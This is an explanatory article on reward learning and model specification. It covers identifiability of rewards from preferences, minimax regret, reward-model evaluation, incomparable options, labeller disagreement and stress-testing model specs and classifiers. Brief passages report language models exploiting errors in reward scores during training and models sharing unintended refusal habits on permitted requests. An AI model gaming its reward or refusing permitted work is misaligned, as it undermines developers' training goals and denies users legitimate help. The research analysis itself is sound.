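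Such comparisons reveal more if people sometimes prefer the worse outcome, but do so less often when the difference is larger. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of preferring an outcome worth d more points is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how consistent the person is. With β = 1, the owner picks the better outcome 73% of the time when it is worth one more point, and 88% of the time when it is worth two. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how much better one outcome is. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering behaviour of any length, identify the reward for every step that can occur in the training environment, but not for steps that were impossible there. For example, if the builders put a pond in the garden, the robot has to guess the reward for falling into it.

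A perfectly consistent owner's choices reveal only a ranking of outcomes. Someone who always ranks the gate above the road and the road above the flower bed might value them at 10, 0.5 and −8. If the garden route has even odds of ending at the gate or in the flower bed, it averages 1 and is the best choice. With values of 10, 0.5 and −12, the ranking is the same, but the garden route averages −1 and the robot should take the road. A ranking of single outcomes therefore cannot determine what the robot should do, even in the original environment. Noisy choices do provide extra information, but it depends heavily on people making mistakes in exactly the pattern built into the model.

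Watching the owner in several environments also helps. Observations with the flower bed at 50% and at 90% supply both of the equations above, which are enough to find x and y now that L is known. More trips through the unchanged garden would add nothing. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated layouts, where the range of rewards that remained possible depended on the layouts rather than on the amount of feedback.

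A simpler remedy is to assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. This merges the two garden rewards into one, but only by assuming that the owner doesn't care where the robot ends up.

### From yes or no to an amount

A use fails the criterion of Skalse and colleagues if even one fitting reward would change its result, however little the change matters. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) illustrates the problem with two rewards. The first gives 1 point for action a₁ and none for a₂. The second gives 0.99 for a₁ and 1 for a₂ (the paper uses a general small difference Δ, which is 0.01 here). The optimal actions differ, so the use fails, but an agent that always takes a₁ loses at most 0.01.

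Lazzati and Metelli therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a loss. If the use is choosing a policy, the loss is regret:

regret of policy x under reward r = (best average total under r) − (average total of x under r)

The true reward is somewhere in the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the evidence. For each policy, they find the fitting reward that makes its regret largest, and they choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. They call this remaining regret the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use. If it is zero, one policy is best under every fitting reward. If it is small, the ambiguity hardly matters, even though different policies may be best under different fitting rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also trains agents to minimise a worst-case regret.

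The result depends on which rewards people are prepared to consider. In the garden, with the flower bed 90% likely:

| Rewards under consideration | Worst regret, garden | Worst regret, road |
|---|---|---|
| The two in the example | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| All that fit, with payoffs from −10 to 10 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| All that fit, with no limit on payoffs | unlimited | unlimited |

With only the two original rewards, the robot should take the road, where it risks losing half a point. If the payoffs can be anything between −10 and 10, the garden looks slightly safer. The figure of 7.7 comes from a reward of −8 at the gate and 10 in the flower bed, which means the owner wants the robot to trample the flowers. Few owners do, but a worst-case calculation gives that possibility full weight until somebody rules it out. Choosing the garden at random on about 53% of trips would reduce the worst average regret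 to 3.6.

Lazzati and Metelli raise similar objections in a companion paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). Without limits on the rewards, the worst case is infinite for every policy, and with limits, nobody knows how the choice of limits biases the answer. A policy chosen for its worst case may also be too cautious, and it is generally hard to compute. They propose planning with an average of the fitting rewards instead. With equal weight on all the permitted garden rewards, the average is 1 point at both places, so the robot stays on the garden route. But the road would be better under about 47% of those rewards, and the robot could still lose 6.7 points a trip. The paper also shows that equal weights make some policies more likely than others to be optimal before there is any evidence, and it constructs weights that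 avoid this.

The worst-case approach is easier to defend when mistakes are serious and a moderate option exists. Suppose one fitting reward gives three treatments 1, 0 and 0.5 points, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Choosing either of the first two treatments risks losing 1 point, while choosing the third loses 0.5 whichever reward is true. The third treatment isn't the best under either reward, so a program that picks any fitting reward and follows it will never choose that treatment.

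Lazzati and Metelli provide a practical program, Rob-ReL, for the narrower use of estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m that any fitting reward allows, then reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2.

One test of the program used a simulated three-lane road, where a person called Alice valued three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 points. The program had to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed it only to between −0.62 and 1.02, so the program answered 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have doubled that error. The range includes zero, so the feedback could not establish which policy Alice preferred.

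That simulation used exact values for the policies and the environment. When Rob-ReL has to estimate them from samples, a theorem guarantees that, with high probability, its error exceeds the best possible worst case by no more than a chosen ε. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. More samples do not reduce the 0.82, which falls only if Alice gives more feedback.

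### When the use is unknown

The criterion requires people to know what they will use the model for, and Lazzati and Metelli think they almost always do. That assumption is fair for a robot with one job, but much less plausible for a general-purpose language model, whose developers cannot list everything people will ask of it.

The reward models that companies use to build language models have more than one use. A reward model scores answers, and developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks as people would. In best-of-N, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In training, the language model is changed to earn higher scores. Two reward models that rank all answers identically always pick the same answer in best-of-N, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues,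 2025) shows that they can have very different effects in training.

Training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can even train a language model more slowly than a very inaccurate one, and a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another. Their experiments, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory.

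Neither best-of-N results nor benchmark scores reliably show how well a reward model will work in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N, but in training two of them soon led the language model to exploit errors in the scores, and the quality of its answers fell. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. The exceptions were mostly reward models built from a different starting model, which often failed to help even when they scored highly.

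If developers know the range of possible uses, they can minimise the worst loss across all of them. Lazzati and Metelli describe this approach for someone who must later evaluate a course of events but does not yet know which one. Adding a use to the range can raise the worst loss but never lower it. Evidence that suffices for every conceivable use would have to identify the true reward exactly, because one possible use is to report the reward.

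### When the assumptions or the data fall short

The guarantees also assume that the true reward is among the candidates and that the program has a correct model of how people's choices reflect what they want. Skalse and Abate find that how wrong this model can be again depends on the use. If users only need an optimal policy, a program that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices can tolerate many departures from that pattern, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. If users need a correct ranking of all policies, the program can be wrong only about how consistent the person is. A program that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error of this kind.

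Stronger assumptions make the calculated worst case look better because they leave fewer rewards to consider. Lazzati and Metelli point out that they also increase the risk of excluding the truth. Assuming that the owner is indifferent to the flowers would make the robot's calculated regret zero, whatever the owner actually wants. The calculation can't show that the assumption is wrong, because it covers only the rewards the assumption allows.

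With limited data, both problems add up. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, whatever learning method people use, some true reward forces a regret of the order of:

√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N)

Here ε is the average squared error of the best candidate, N the number of observations, |F| the number of candidates and R_max the largest possible reward. C is larger when the data cover the relevant choices less well. Quadrupling the data halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The first term disappears only if the candidates include the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes how, in practice, a language model trained on a reward model too simple to express the true reward can end up with a worse policy than it could have learned.

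For a general-purpose model, nobody can show that an ambiguity is harmless in every use. To find harm, though, an overseer needs only one foreseeable use in which two rewards that fit the evidence recommend different actions and following the wrong one would cause a large loss. The evidence is then insufficient for that use. The overseer can look for such cases without a complete list of uses. A search that finds none shows harmlessness only for the uses and environments checked, and only if the assumptions about people's choices were roughly right.

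All these calculations also need a true reward to measure the loss against. In the garden example, that means a definite number of points for the flower bed, which the owner may never have decided.

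## Indifference, incomparable options and gaps in the instructions

Like the robot's owner, who never decided what the flowers were worth, people often leave a model without a way to choose between two behaviours. A model's specification is everything people use to convey what they want from it, including data, rewards and written rules. A specification can fail to settle a choice for four reasons: indifference, incomparability, silence and contradiction.

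Indifference means the owner has considered two routes and values them equally. If one is ten seconds shorter, the owner will want the robot to take it. Incomparability means the owner ranks neither route above the other, but a small advantage wouldn't settle the choice. One route might spare the flowers while the other avoids waking a neighbour, and the owner would be just as torn if either were ten seconds shorter. Silence means the specification does not cover the case, whatever the owner would say if asked. Nobody mentioned ponds, for example, because the garden did not have one. A contradiction arises if the owner has told the robot always to take the shortest path and never to cross the flower bed, but the shortest path crosses it.

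Indifference and incomparability are facts about the principal, while silence and contradiction are facts about the instructions, so a gap in the instructions is not evidence that the principal is indifferent. For example, an owner who never mentioned the pond probably still has a strong preference that the robot stay out of it.

### Picking and choosing

*Picking and Choosing* (Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes choosing, which means deciding for a reason, from picking, which people do when they are strictly indifferent. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one. Such cases are very common, and everyday life would be much harder if people looked for a reason every time.

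People may also have to pick when they care a lot about the outcome. Someone who must open one of two identical doors, without knowing what is behind either, can reasonably pick at random even if one hides something terrible. Someone booking a hotel may pick from a long list because comparing the options carefully would take more time than it is worth. The number of disagreements can be the same in all these cases, as it was for the synonyms and the drug doses.

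A choice can lack a clear winner without being a case for picking. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) describes difficult choices as typically involving serious consequences and a clash of values. A person facing one has plenty of reasons, but they favor different options.

### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave the example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lays it out in this form:

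1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally good.

Premise 1 rules out "better" and "worse". Premises 2 and 3 together rule out "equally good", because anything better than A would also be better than an option exactly as good as A.

Some critics attribute the appearance to ignorance. One career may be better for this person, by more than the extra pay is worth, even though the person cannot tell. In that case, premise 1 is false. Others think the logic of comparative words such as "better" guarantees that one of any two things is at least as good as the other.

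Another objection appeals to vagueness. For some people, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we count their hairs. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist, so incomparability is ruled out because vagueness obviously exists. But his proof rests on a disputed principle to which critics have found many counterexamples.

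Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation "on a par". To argue that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so working back along the line makes Mozart comparable with Michelangelo too. Step-by-step arguments of this kind often depend on vague words, as in the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap, but Chang argues separately that hers does not.

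According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. By this definition, two models that tend to favor different options could both be reasonable when the options are on a par.

An overseer can use the test without settling this debate. In practice, they can treat two options as incomparable whenever a small improvement to one fails to decide the choice, whether philosophers would explain this by vagueness, parity or a complete lack of comparison. The exception is ignorance, because more information could show that one option was better all along. A principal who still cannot rank two options after a small improvement to one should therefore also consider whether any further fact would settle the choice.

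### Three answers to test

Suppose two equally good models draft a manager's email. One writes "the meeting starts at nine" and the other "the meeting begins at nine". The manager doesn't mind which. If one draft also gave the room number, the manager would prefer it. That small improvement is enough to settle the choice, so the manager was indifferent between the two wordings.

Next, a user asks for an opinion of a novel they spent ten years writing. One model says frankly that the plot does not work, and the other praises the prose and leaves the plot out. When shown both kinds of answer about somebody else's book, the user cannot rank them. Removing a clumsy sentence improves the frank answer, but the user still cannot say that it is better than the gentle one, because honesty and kindness conflict here and the improvement is too small to settle the conflict.

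The last case is one that nobody foresaw. An assistant that handles a firm's mail receives a message from the daughter of an employee who died last week. She asks for the family photographs on his work computer. One model sends them, while another declines and gives her the number of the personnel office. The firm's instructions don't cover such requests or show what the manager wants, so somebody has to ask. The manager may say at once that nothing should be sent until someone has confirmed who she is, in which case the model that sent the photographs made a mistake. The manager may instead be indifferent to which response the assistant gives, or torn between the two.

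| | Does a small improvement decide? | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Yes | Let the model pick |
| Incomparability | No | Ask whether further facts would help, and treat the choice as one that matters |
| Silence | Unknown until the principal considers the case | Ask the principal and extend the instructions |
| Contradiction | Unknown until the principal considers the case | Ask the principal which rule comes first |

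Treating incomparable options as if they were equally good can do harm over several steps. Suppose the assistant has written the improved version of the frank answer. A second model replaces it with the gentle answer, which is no worse. A third replaces the gentle answer with the original frank one, which still has the clumsy sentence but is no worse than the gentle one. Each replacement was permissible, but the user ends up with a definitely worse answer than the first one. This cannot happen with true indifference, because every answer in the chain would be as good as the first.

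### Why one score cannot represent incomparability

Reward models give each answer a single number, and no set of such numbers can represent the user's attitude to the novel reviews. The user ranks neither the frank review nor the gentle one above the other, so their scores would have to be equal. The improved frank review must score higher than the original, so it would also score higher than the gentle one, even though the user does not prefer it to the gentle one. Ullmann-Margalit makes a related point about rational choice theory. If the aim is to maximise some value, no choice is difficult in principle, though the calculation may be.

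A range of scores can do better. Suppose the user rates the frank review 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and the gentle one 4 and 7. The user thinks honesty should count for between 40% and 60% of the total but has no exact figure in mind. Removing the clumsy sentence raises both of the frank review's ratings by 0.2.

| | Honesty counts for 40% | Honesty counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Frank review | 5.0 | 6.0 |
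| Frank review, improved | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Gentle review | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The gentle review scores higher than the frank one at one end of the range of weights and lower at the other, with or without the improvement. The frank review would need to gain more than 0.8 points to score higher across the whole range. The two emails score equally at every weight, so any improvement to one gives it the higher score.

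The objection from ignorance also fits these numbers. The user may have an exact weight, say 45%, but not have worked it out yet. The gentle review would then be better by 0.4 points, or by 0.2 after the improvement, and a model that gave the frank review would be making a small mistake. The table looks the same whether the user has an exact weight or not, so the overseer has to see whether the user's answers settle on one weight as the user considers more examples.

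### When people label the same case differently

Developers get much of a model's specification from labellers, people who mark examples with the answers the model should learn. Labellers often disagree, and researchers call the disagreement "human label variation" when it has a legitimate reason. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives the example of a text stating that technological advances generally come in waves. Of 100 people asked whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves, 82 said yes, 17 said the text left it open and 1 said no. The answer depends partly on how people think electronics relates to technology in general.

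The number of dissenters doesn't show whether they made a mistake. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) warn against the circular argument of taking disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then using that subjectivity to argue that the disagreement is legitimate.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, looked for independent evidence in the labellers' reasons. They took 500 pairs of sentences from a collection already known for disagreement. Four labellers trained in the field decided whether the first sentence in each pair made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could give a pair more than one label and explained each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 labels with explanations.

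At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgments. The team counted a label for a pair of sentences as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

In one example text, a newspaper's price for preprints, a type of advertising insert, might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. Four labellers had to decide whether preprints can cost as much as $5. Two said they couldn't tell from the text, because it gives only the lowest price. One said yes, but all four later rejected that labeller's explanation. The fourth said no, because the text mentions cents and not dollars. Two colleagues accepted this reasoning, but the labeller who gave it rejected it on a second look, so both answers count as errors.

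The labellers stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. If each label is counted once per pair of sentences, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, about 15%. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the original disagreement did not come from mistakes, at least by the labellers' own standards. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the team removed the labels that labellers had given and then rejected. It reached 0.69 when the team kept only labels that at least two of the other three labellers accepted, but part of that rise is automatic because this step removes labels that others disagree with.

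Explanations were somewhat better than votes at revealing errors. Of the 100 labels that the other labellers approved of least, 47 were errors, compared with 42 of the 100 labels that the fewest of the four labellers had chosen. A vote among 100 crowd workers did worse, with 35 errors among the 100 least popular labels. Random selection would have found about 15.

However, this definition of an error leaves out the mistake of a labeller who misreads a sentence the same way twice. It also wrongly attributes an error to a labeller who gives up a sound answer after reading a colleague's explanation.

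### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, built a statistical framework for such data and tested it on the VariErr labels. Their starting point treats a person's tendency to give the right label as a sum:

tendency = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label of item j, and β_j is how hard the item is for everybody. The term ρ_i represents person i's lasting habits, such as carelessness or strictness, and σ_ijt represents passing influences on occasion t, such as tiredness. For tasks on which people can legitimately differ, the team replaces the shared truth μ_j with a personal one, μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the difference between person i's reading of the item and the common one.

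Whether a label counts as an error depends on the standard used. When the team compared labels with the consensus, errors depended more on the item than on the labeller (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they compared each label with the same labeller's later judgment, almost all the structured variation was between labellers (1.19, compared with 0.05 for items). For ambiguous items, where labellers accepted more than one answer, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high, but the odds that a labeller later rejected their own label were about a third lower. Both results follow partly from the method, because the team used the same judgments to identify ambiguous items. A labeller who stands by an unpopular answer helps make the item count as ambiguous.

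Chew and colleagues also analysed who accepts whose explanations. The variance between items should be by far the largest if disagreement comes mainly from hard items, whereas the variances between labellers and between particular pairs of labeller and judge should be by far the largest if people have different but stable readings. The variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. They conclude that personal truths describe the data better. The figures look more mixed, since items vary far more than pairs do, and the large variance between judges may only mean that some people are stricter. Only four people took part, and in four of the 16 pairs, the labeller and judge were the same person. Chew and colleagues caution that two labellers may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut.

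The framework's measure of passing influences is also weak in this test because nobody labelled the same sentences twice. The two "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same label, with or without taking its explanation into account.

### From labellers to models

Legitimate variation between people differs from indifference, because two labellers who disagree may each have a firm preference. A model that picks one of their answers will then disappoint the other labeller. Xu and colleagues therefore separate variation from ties, in which a labeller has no preference between two answers. They also note that some ties occur because the options are equally good, and others because people cannot compare them. A "tie" button records both kinds the same way. A follow-up question that slightly improves one answer could separate them, because a labeller who valued the two equally would now prefer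 the improved one.

Many preference datasets don't offer a neutral answer, and tests on language models show that forcing a choice can hide how often a model would take neither side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48% and 100% of responses took neither side, depending on the model. The comparisons in which a model took a side were more informative. For one large Llama model, the correlation between its stated ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the ranking left out neutral answers. These are the models' own stated preferences, not those of a principal, and a model that always answers "depends" reveals very little about what it prefers.

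The VariErr procedure would be easy to run on disagreeing models. Each model would answer and explain its answer, then judge all the explanations in a fresh session. If a model rejected its own answer, the answer was probably a slip. But a model accepting its own answer would be much weaker evidence than a person doing so. Labellers in VariErr can be the standard for their own labels because the question is what they meant, whereas a model's answer has to be judged by what the principal wants. If a skin cancer classifier that had learned to rely on surgical ink could explain itself, it might accept that reasoning every time, and other models with the same training data might agree. A model's explanation may also fail to describe how it reached the answer.

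The method transfers better if the principal, or somebody who knows the principal's wishes, does the judging. Suppose one model recommends 5 mg of a drug and another 50 mg, and the second model's explanation treats the patient's weight in kilograms as pounds. A doctor can reject that explanation without working out the correct dose from scratch. If the principal accepts both explanations, slightly improving one of the answers can show whether the principal is indifferent. This takes far more of people's time than counting disagreements, so it is practical only for a sample of cases.

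### Testing a written specification

Some developers publish written rules for their models, often called a model spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for situations that such rules fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a trade-off between the two values, then wrote two more versions, one leaning strongly towards each value. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the team had more than 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were clearly distinct.

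Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 for a response that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and then placed every response on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

D(x, M) = max over the two values v of SD{ r_i^v : i in M }

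Here x is the request, M is the group of models, and r_i^v is model i's position on the scale for value v. The team called disagreement high when D was at least 1.5. D is exactly 1.5 if six models score 1 and six score 4. It can reach that level only if at least two models are three or more points apart. In more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in over 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially.

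The next step tested whether disagreement points to faults in the rules. The five OpenAI models share a published specification, and the team used its April 2025 version. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read the whole document and ruled every response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if a majority of the judges called it either non-compliant or ambiguous. The team drew 1,000 scenarios from each of three pools:

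| | All scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass, some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative. If the rules are clear, at least one of five very different responses should be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues therefore read failure by all five models as a sign of a problem in the specification, and the examples they examined include contradictions. For example, a user may ask for information that is risky in general but useful for legitimate research. Providing it breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

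A failure by all five models can also have another cause. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The team sees a tension between that rule and the one on factual accuracy, but the models might instead share a habit of refusing that their developer did not intend. The requests were designed to provoke conflict, so these percentages don't show how often the rules fail in ordinary use.

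The twelve models are not a Rashomon set, because they come from four companies, differ in size, data and training, and the team did not select them for similar error on a common test. Even the five OpenAI models include smaller, less capable versions. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from one model being worse than another. Some may also come from chance, because each model's score for a request rests on one response. To test for underspecification, a developer would have to compare models trained by the same procedure, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their image classifiers.

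### What it means when every response passes

In 17.9% of the scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five responses passed. The specification may deliberately leave room for different responses, or its rules may be too coarse to separate a good response from a poor one. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation and give the example of a user in danger who asks how to build a weapon from household items. All the models refuse to explain how to make a gun, and all their responses pass, but only some suggest lawful ways to stay safe.

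A pass means only that a response breaks no rule. When two responses both pass, developers may be indifferent between them, unable to compare them, or have a clear preference that nobody wrote down. For the user in danger, an unwritten preference seems most likely, since few developers would be indifferent between a bare refusal and one that also helps. Developers could check by ranking the responses that passed. If they consistently rank one higher, the rules are too coarse. If they cannot rank them, they could slightly improve one response and see whether they now prefer it, as they would if they had been indifferent.

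The judges' verdicts are uncertain. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, o3 36% and Gemini 37%. Two judges agreed 72% of the time on average, and at these flagging rates they would agree about 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, was therefore (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate. The results also depend on how the verdicts are combined. Among the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

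Occasional false alarms could explain much of the failure rate in the full pool. If the majority of judges wrongly flagged 5% of compliant responses, independently, all five responses would pass only 77% of the time even if every response followed the rules, which is close to the 76.1% the team observed. False alarms would have to affect about 29% of responses to lower the figure to 17.9%, so they probably don't account for the whole difference between the pools. But the judges may well make more mistakes on hard cases.

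Some of the judges' disagreements concern discretion that the specification explicitly grants. It allows an assistant to push back politely against a request that seems to go against the user's interests. One user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini passed the refusal as polite pushback. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because another provision lets users have their own material transformed. The specification covers requests of this kind by permitting pushback, but it leaves open when a model should use that permission.

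When rules leave room for choice, models tend to lean in consistent directions. In the scenarios with high disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth and OpenAI's models efficiency. These leanings could come from the text the models first learned from, from later training or from each company's own rules. A developer who leaves a choice open because either answer seems acceptable may therefore get the same answer nearly every time. That does no harm if users are indifferent, but if they are torn between honesty and kindness, the model ends up making the choice for all of them.

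## Stated requirements and stress tests

A difference between two models becomes evidence of a fault when it breaks a requirement stated in advance. D'Amour and colleagues call such a requirement a contract, meaning an explicit statement of expected behaviour that an observation could prove false. The held-out test checks only one contract, that a model's average error will stay low on new inputs from the same source. A stress test checks a requirement that the held-out test does not cover.

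A hospital could require a skin cancer classifier to give the same answer for a lesion with and without surgical ink around it. If removing the ink changes one classifier's answer but not another's, the first classifier fails the requirement. If it changes both answers, both classifiers fail, even if they agree on every picture. A stated requirement can therefore expose an error that all the models share.

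Stating the requirement before looking at the results matters because two large models differ in so many ways that anyone who starts from the results can find some group of inputs on which one does worse and call that a fault. In a comparison across 100 groups, about five would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level even if the models were equally good on all of them.

### Subgroups, shifts and matched pairs

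D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. One, the stratified test, splits the ordinary test data by some feature, such as skin type, and measures performance in each group. Suppose a clinic requires a classifier's accuracy on every skin type to stay within five points of its overall accuracy. Two copies both score 80% overall, but on dark skin one scores 78% and the other 70%. The second copy fails the requirement. If it had scored 76% on dark skin, the two copies would still differ, but both would meet the requirement.

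A shifted test uses inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. If the clinic needs 90% accuracy on pictures from its new camera, a copy that scores 93% is acceptable and one that scores 84% is not. The two copies' scores may differ even more on heavily pixelated pictures, but that difference doesn't violate any requirement if the clinic's software rejects those pictures before they reach the model.

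A contrastive test uses matched sets of inputs that differ in only one respect. D'Amour and colleagues had language models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". If the two ratings must be equal, a model that gives 0.8 for the man and 0.6 for the woman fails. Suppose instead that one model gives 0.6 for both and another gives 0.8 for both. The models disagree on both comparisons, but each meets the requirement. This kind of test can be run without knowing the correct rating, because it only checks whether the rating stays the same across the matched inputs.

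### The protocol and its three checks

Testing a single model shows whether that model meets a requirement. To learn whether a training procedure reliably produces models that meet it, D'Amour and colleagues retrain the model several times and change only something that nobody has a reason to prefer, such as the seed. They confirm that the copies have nearly the same held-out score and then run the stress tests on every copy. The image classifiers described earlier gave these results, with average accuracy in percent followed by the standard deviation between copies:

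| Pictures | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of a larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 75.9 ± 0.11 | 86.2 ± 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

All 30 copies of the larger classifier started from the same pretrained network, so their spread excludes any variation that using different pretrained networks would have added.

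Whether the spread is harmful depends on the requirement. If a user needs the larger classifier to reach 40% on low-contrast pictures, practically every copy passes and the spread is harmless. If the user needs 60%, every copy fails, and another seed will not help. If the user needs 45%, about a quarter of the copies would fail (assuming the scores follow a bell curve), and their held-out scores barely help identify which ones.

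D'Amour and colleagues check three things before treating such variation as a sign of underspecification. One is its size, which they compare with the spread on the ordinary test or with an outside yardstick. For example, five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, differed by up to 3.35 points on a test of social stereotypes. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data.

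The team also checks whether copies that rank higher on the ordinary test tend to rank higher on the stress test. If they do, some copies may simply be better models. On objects in unusual settings, the rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.22 for ResNet-50 but 0.47 for the larger classifier, so part of the larger classifier's spread may come from differences in general quality.

The remaining check is whether the differences are systematic, because a copy can do well on a particular set of test cases by luck. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. The best and worst copies were 1.4 points apart on the 10,000 test pictures. Jordan then split those pictures in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so almost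 all their advantage was luck.

If a network's mistakes on different pictures are independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins, chance alone produces this much variance in the test score:

chance variance = (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

Here n is the number of test pictures and ε_i is the share of copies that get picture i wrong. Subtracting this chance variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the copies' true accuracy varies (the exact formula also multiplies by n/(n − 1), which is almost 1). On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and chance alone would produce 0.145, so the true spread was about 0.03. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimates a true spread of 0.034 points on ordinary pictures and 0.257 on sketches. Choosing the copy with the best held-out score is therefore nearly useless, but choosing by a stress test can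 find a copy that is better on that kind of input.

In the formula, ε_i(1 − ε_i) is never more than 1/4, so for the ResNet-50 models, chance can produce a spread of at most √(0.25/50,000), or 0.22 points, on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. The spread on pixelated pictures was more than ten times that, too large for chance to explain. The spread of 0.2 points on objects in unusual settings is too small for this limit to rule out chance, but D'Amour and colleagues found that randomly distributed errors would rarely produce one as large (p = 0.002). Chance could easily explain the spread on the ordinary test (p = 0.20).

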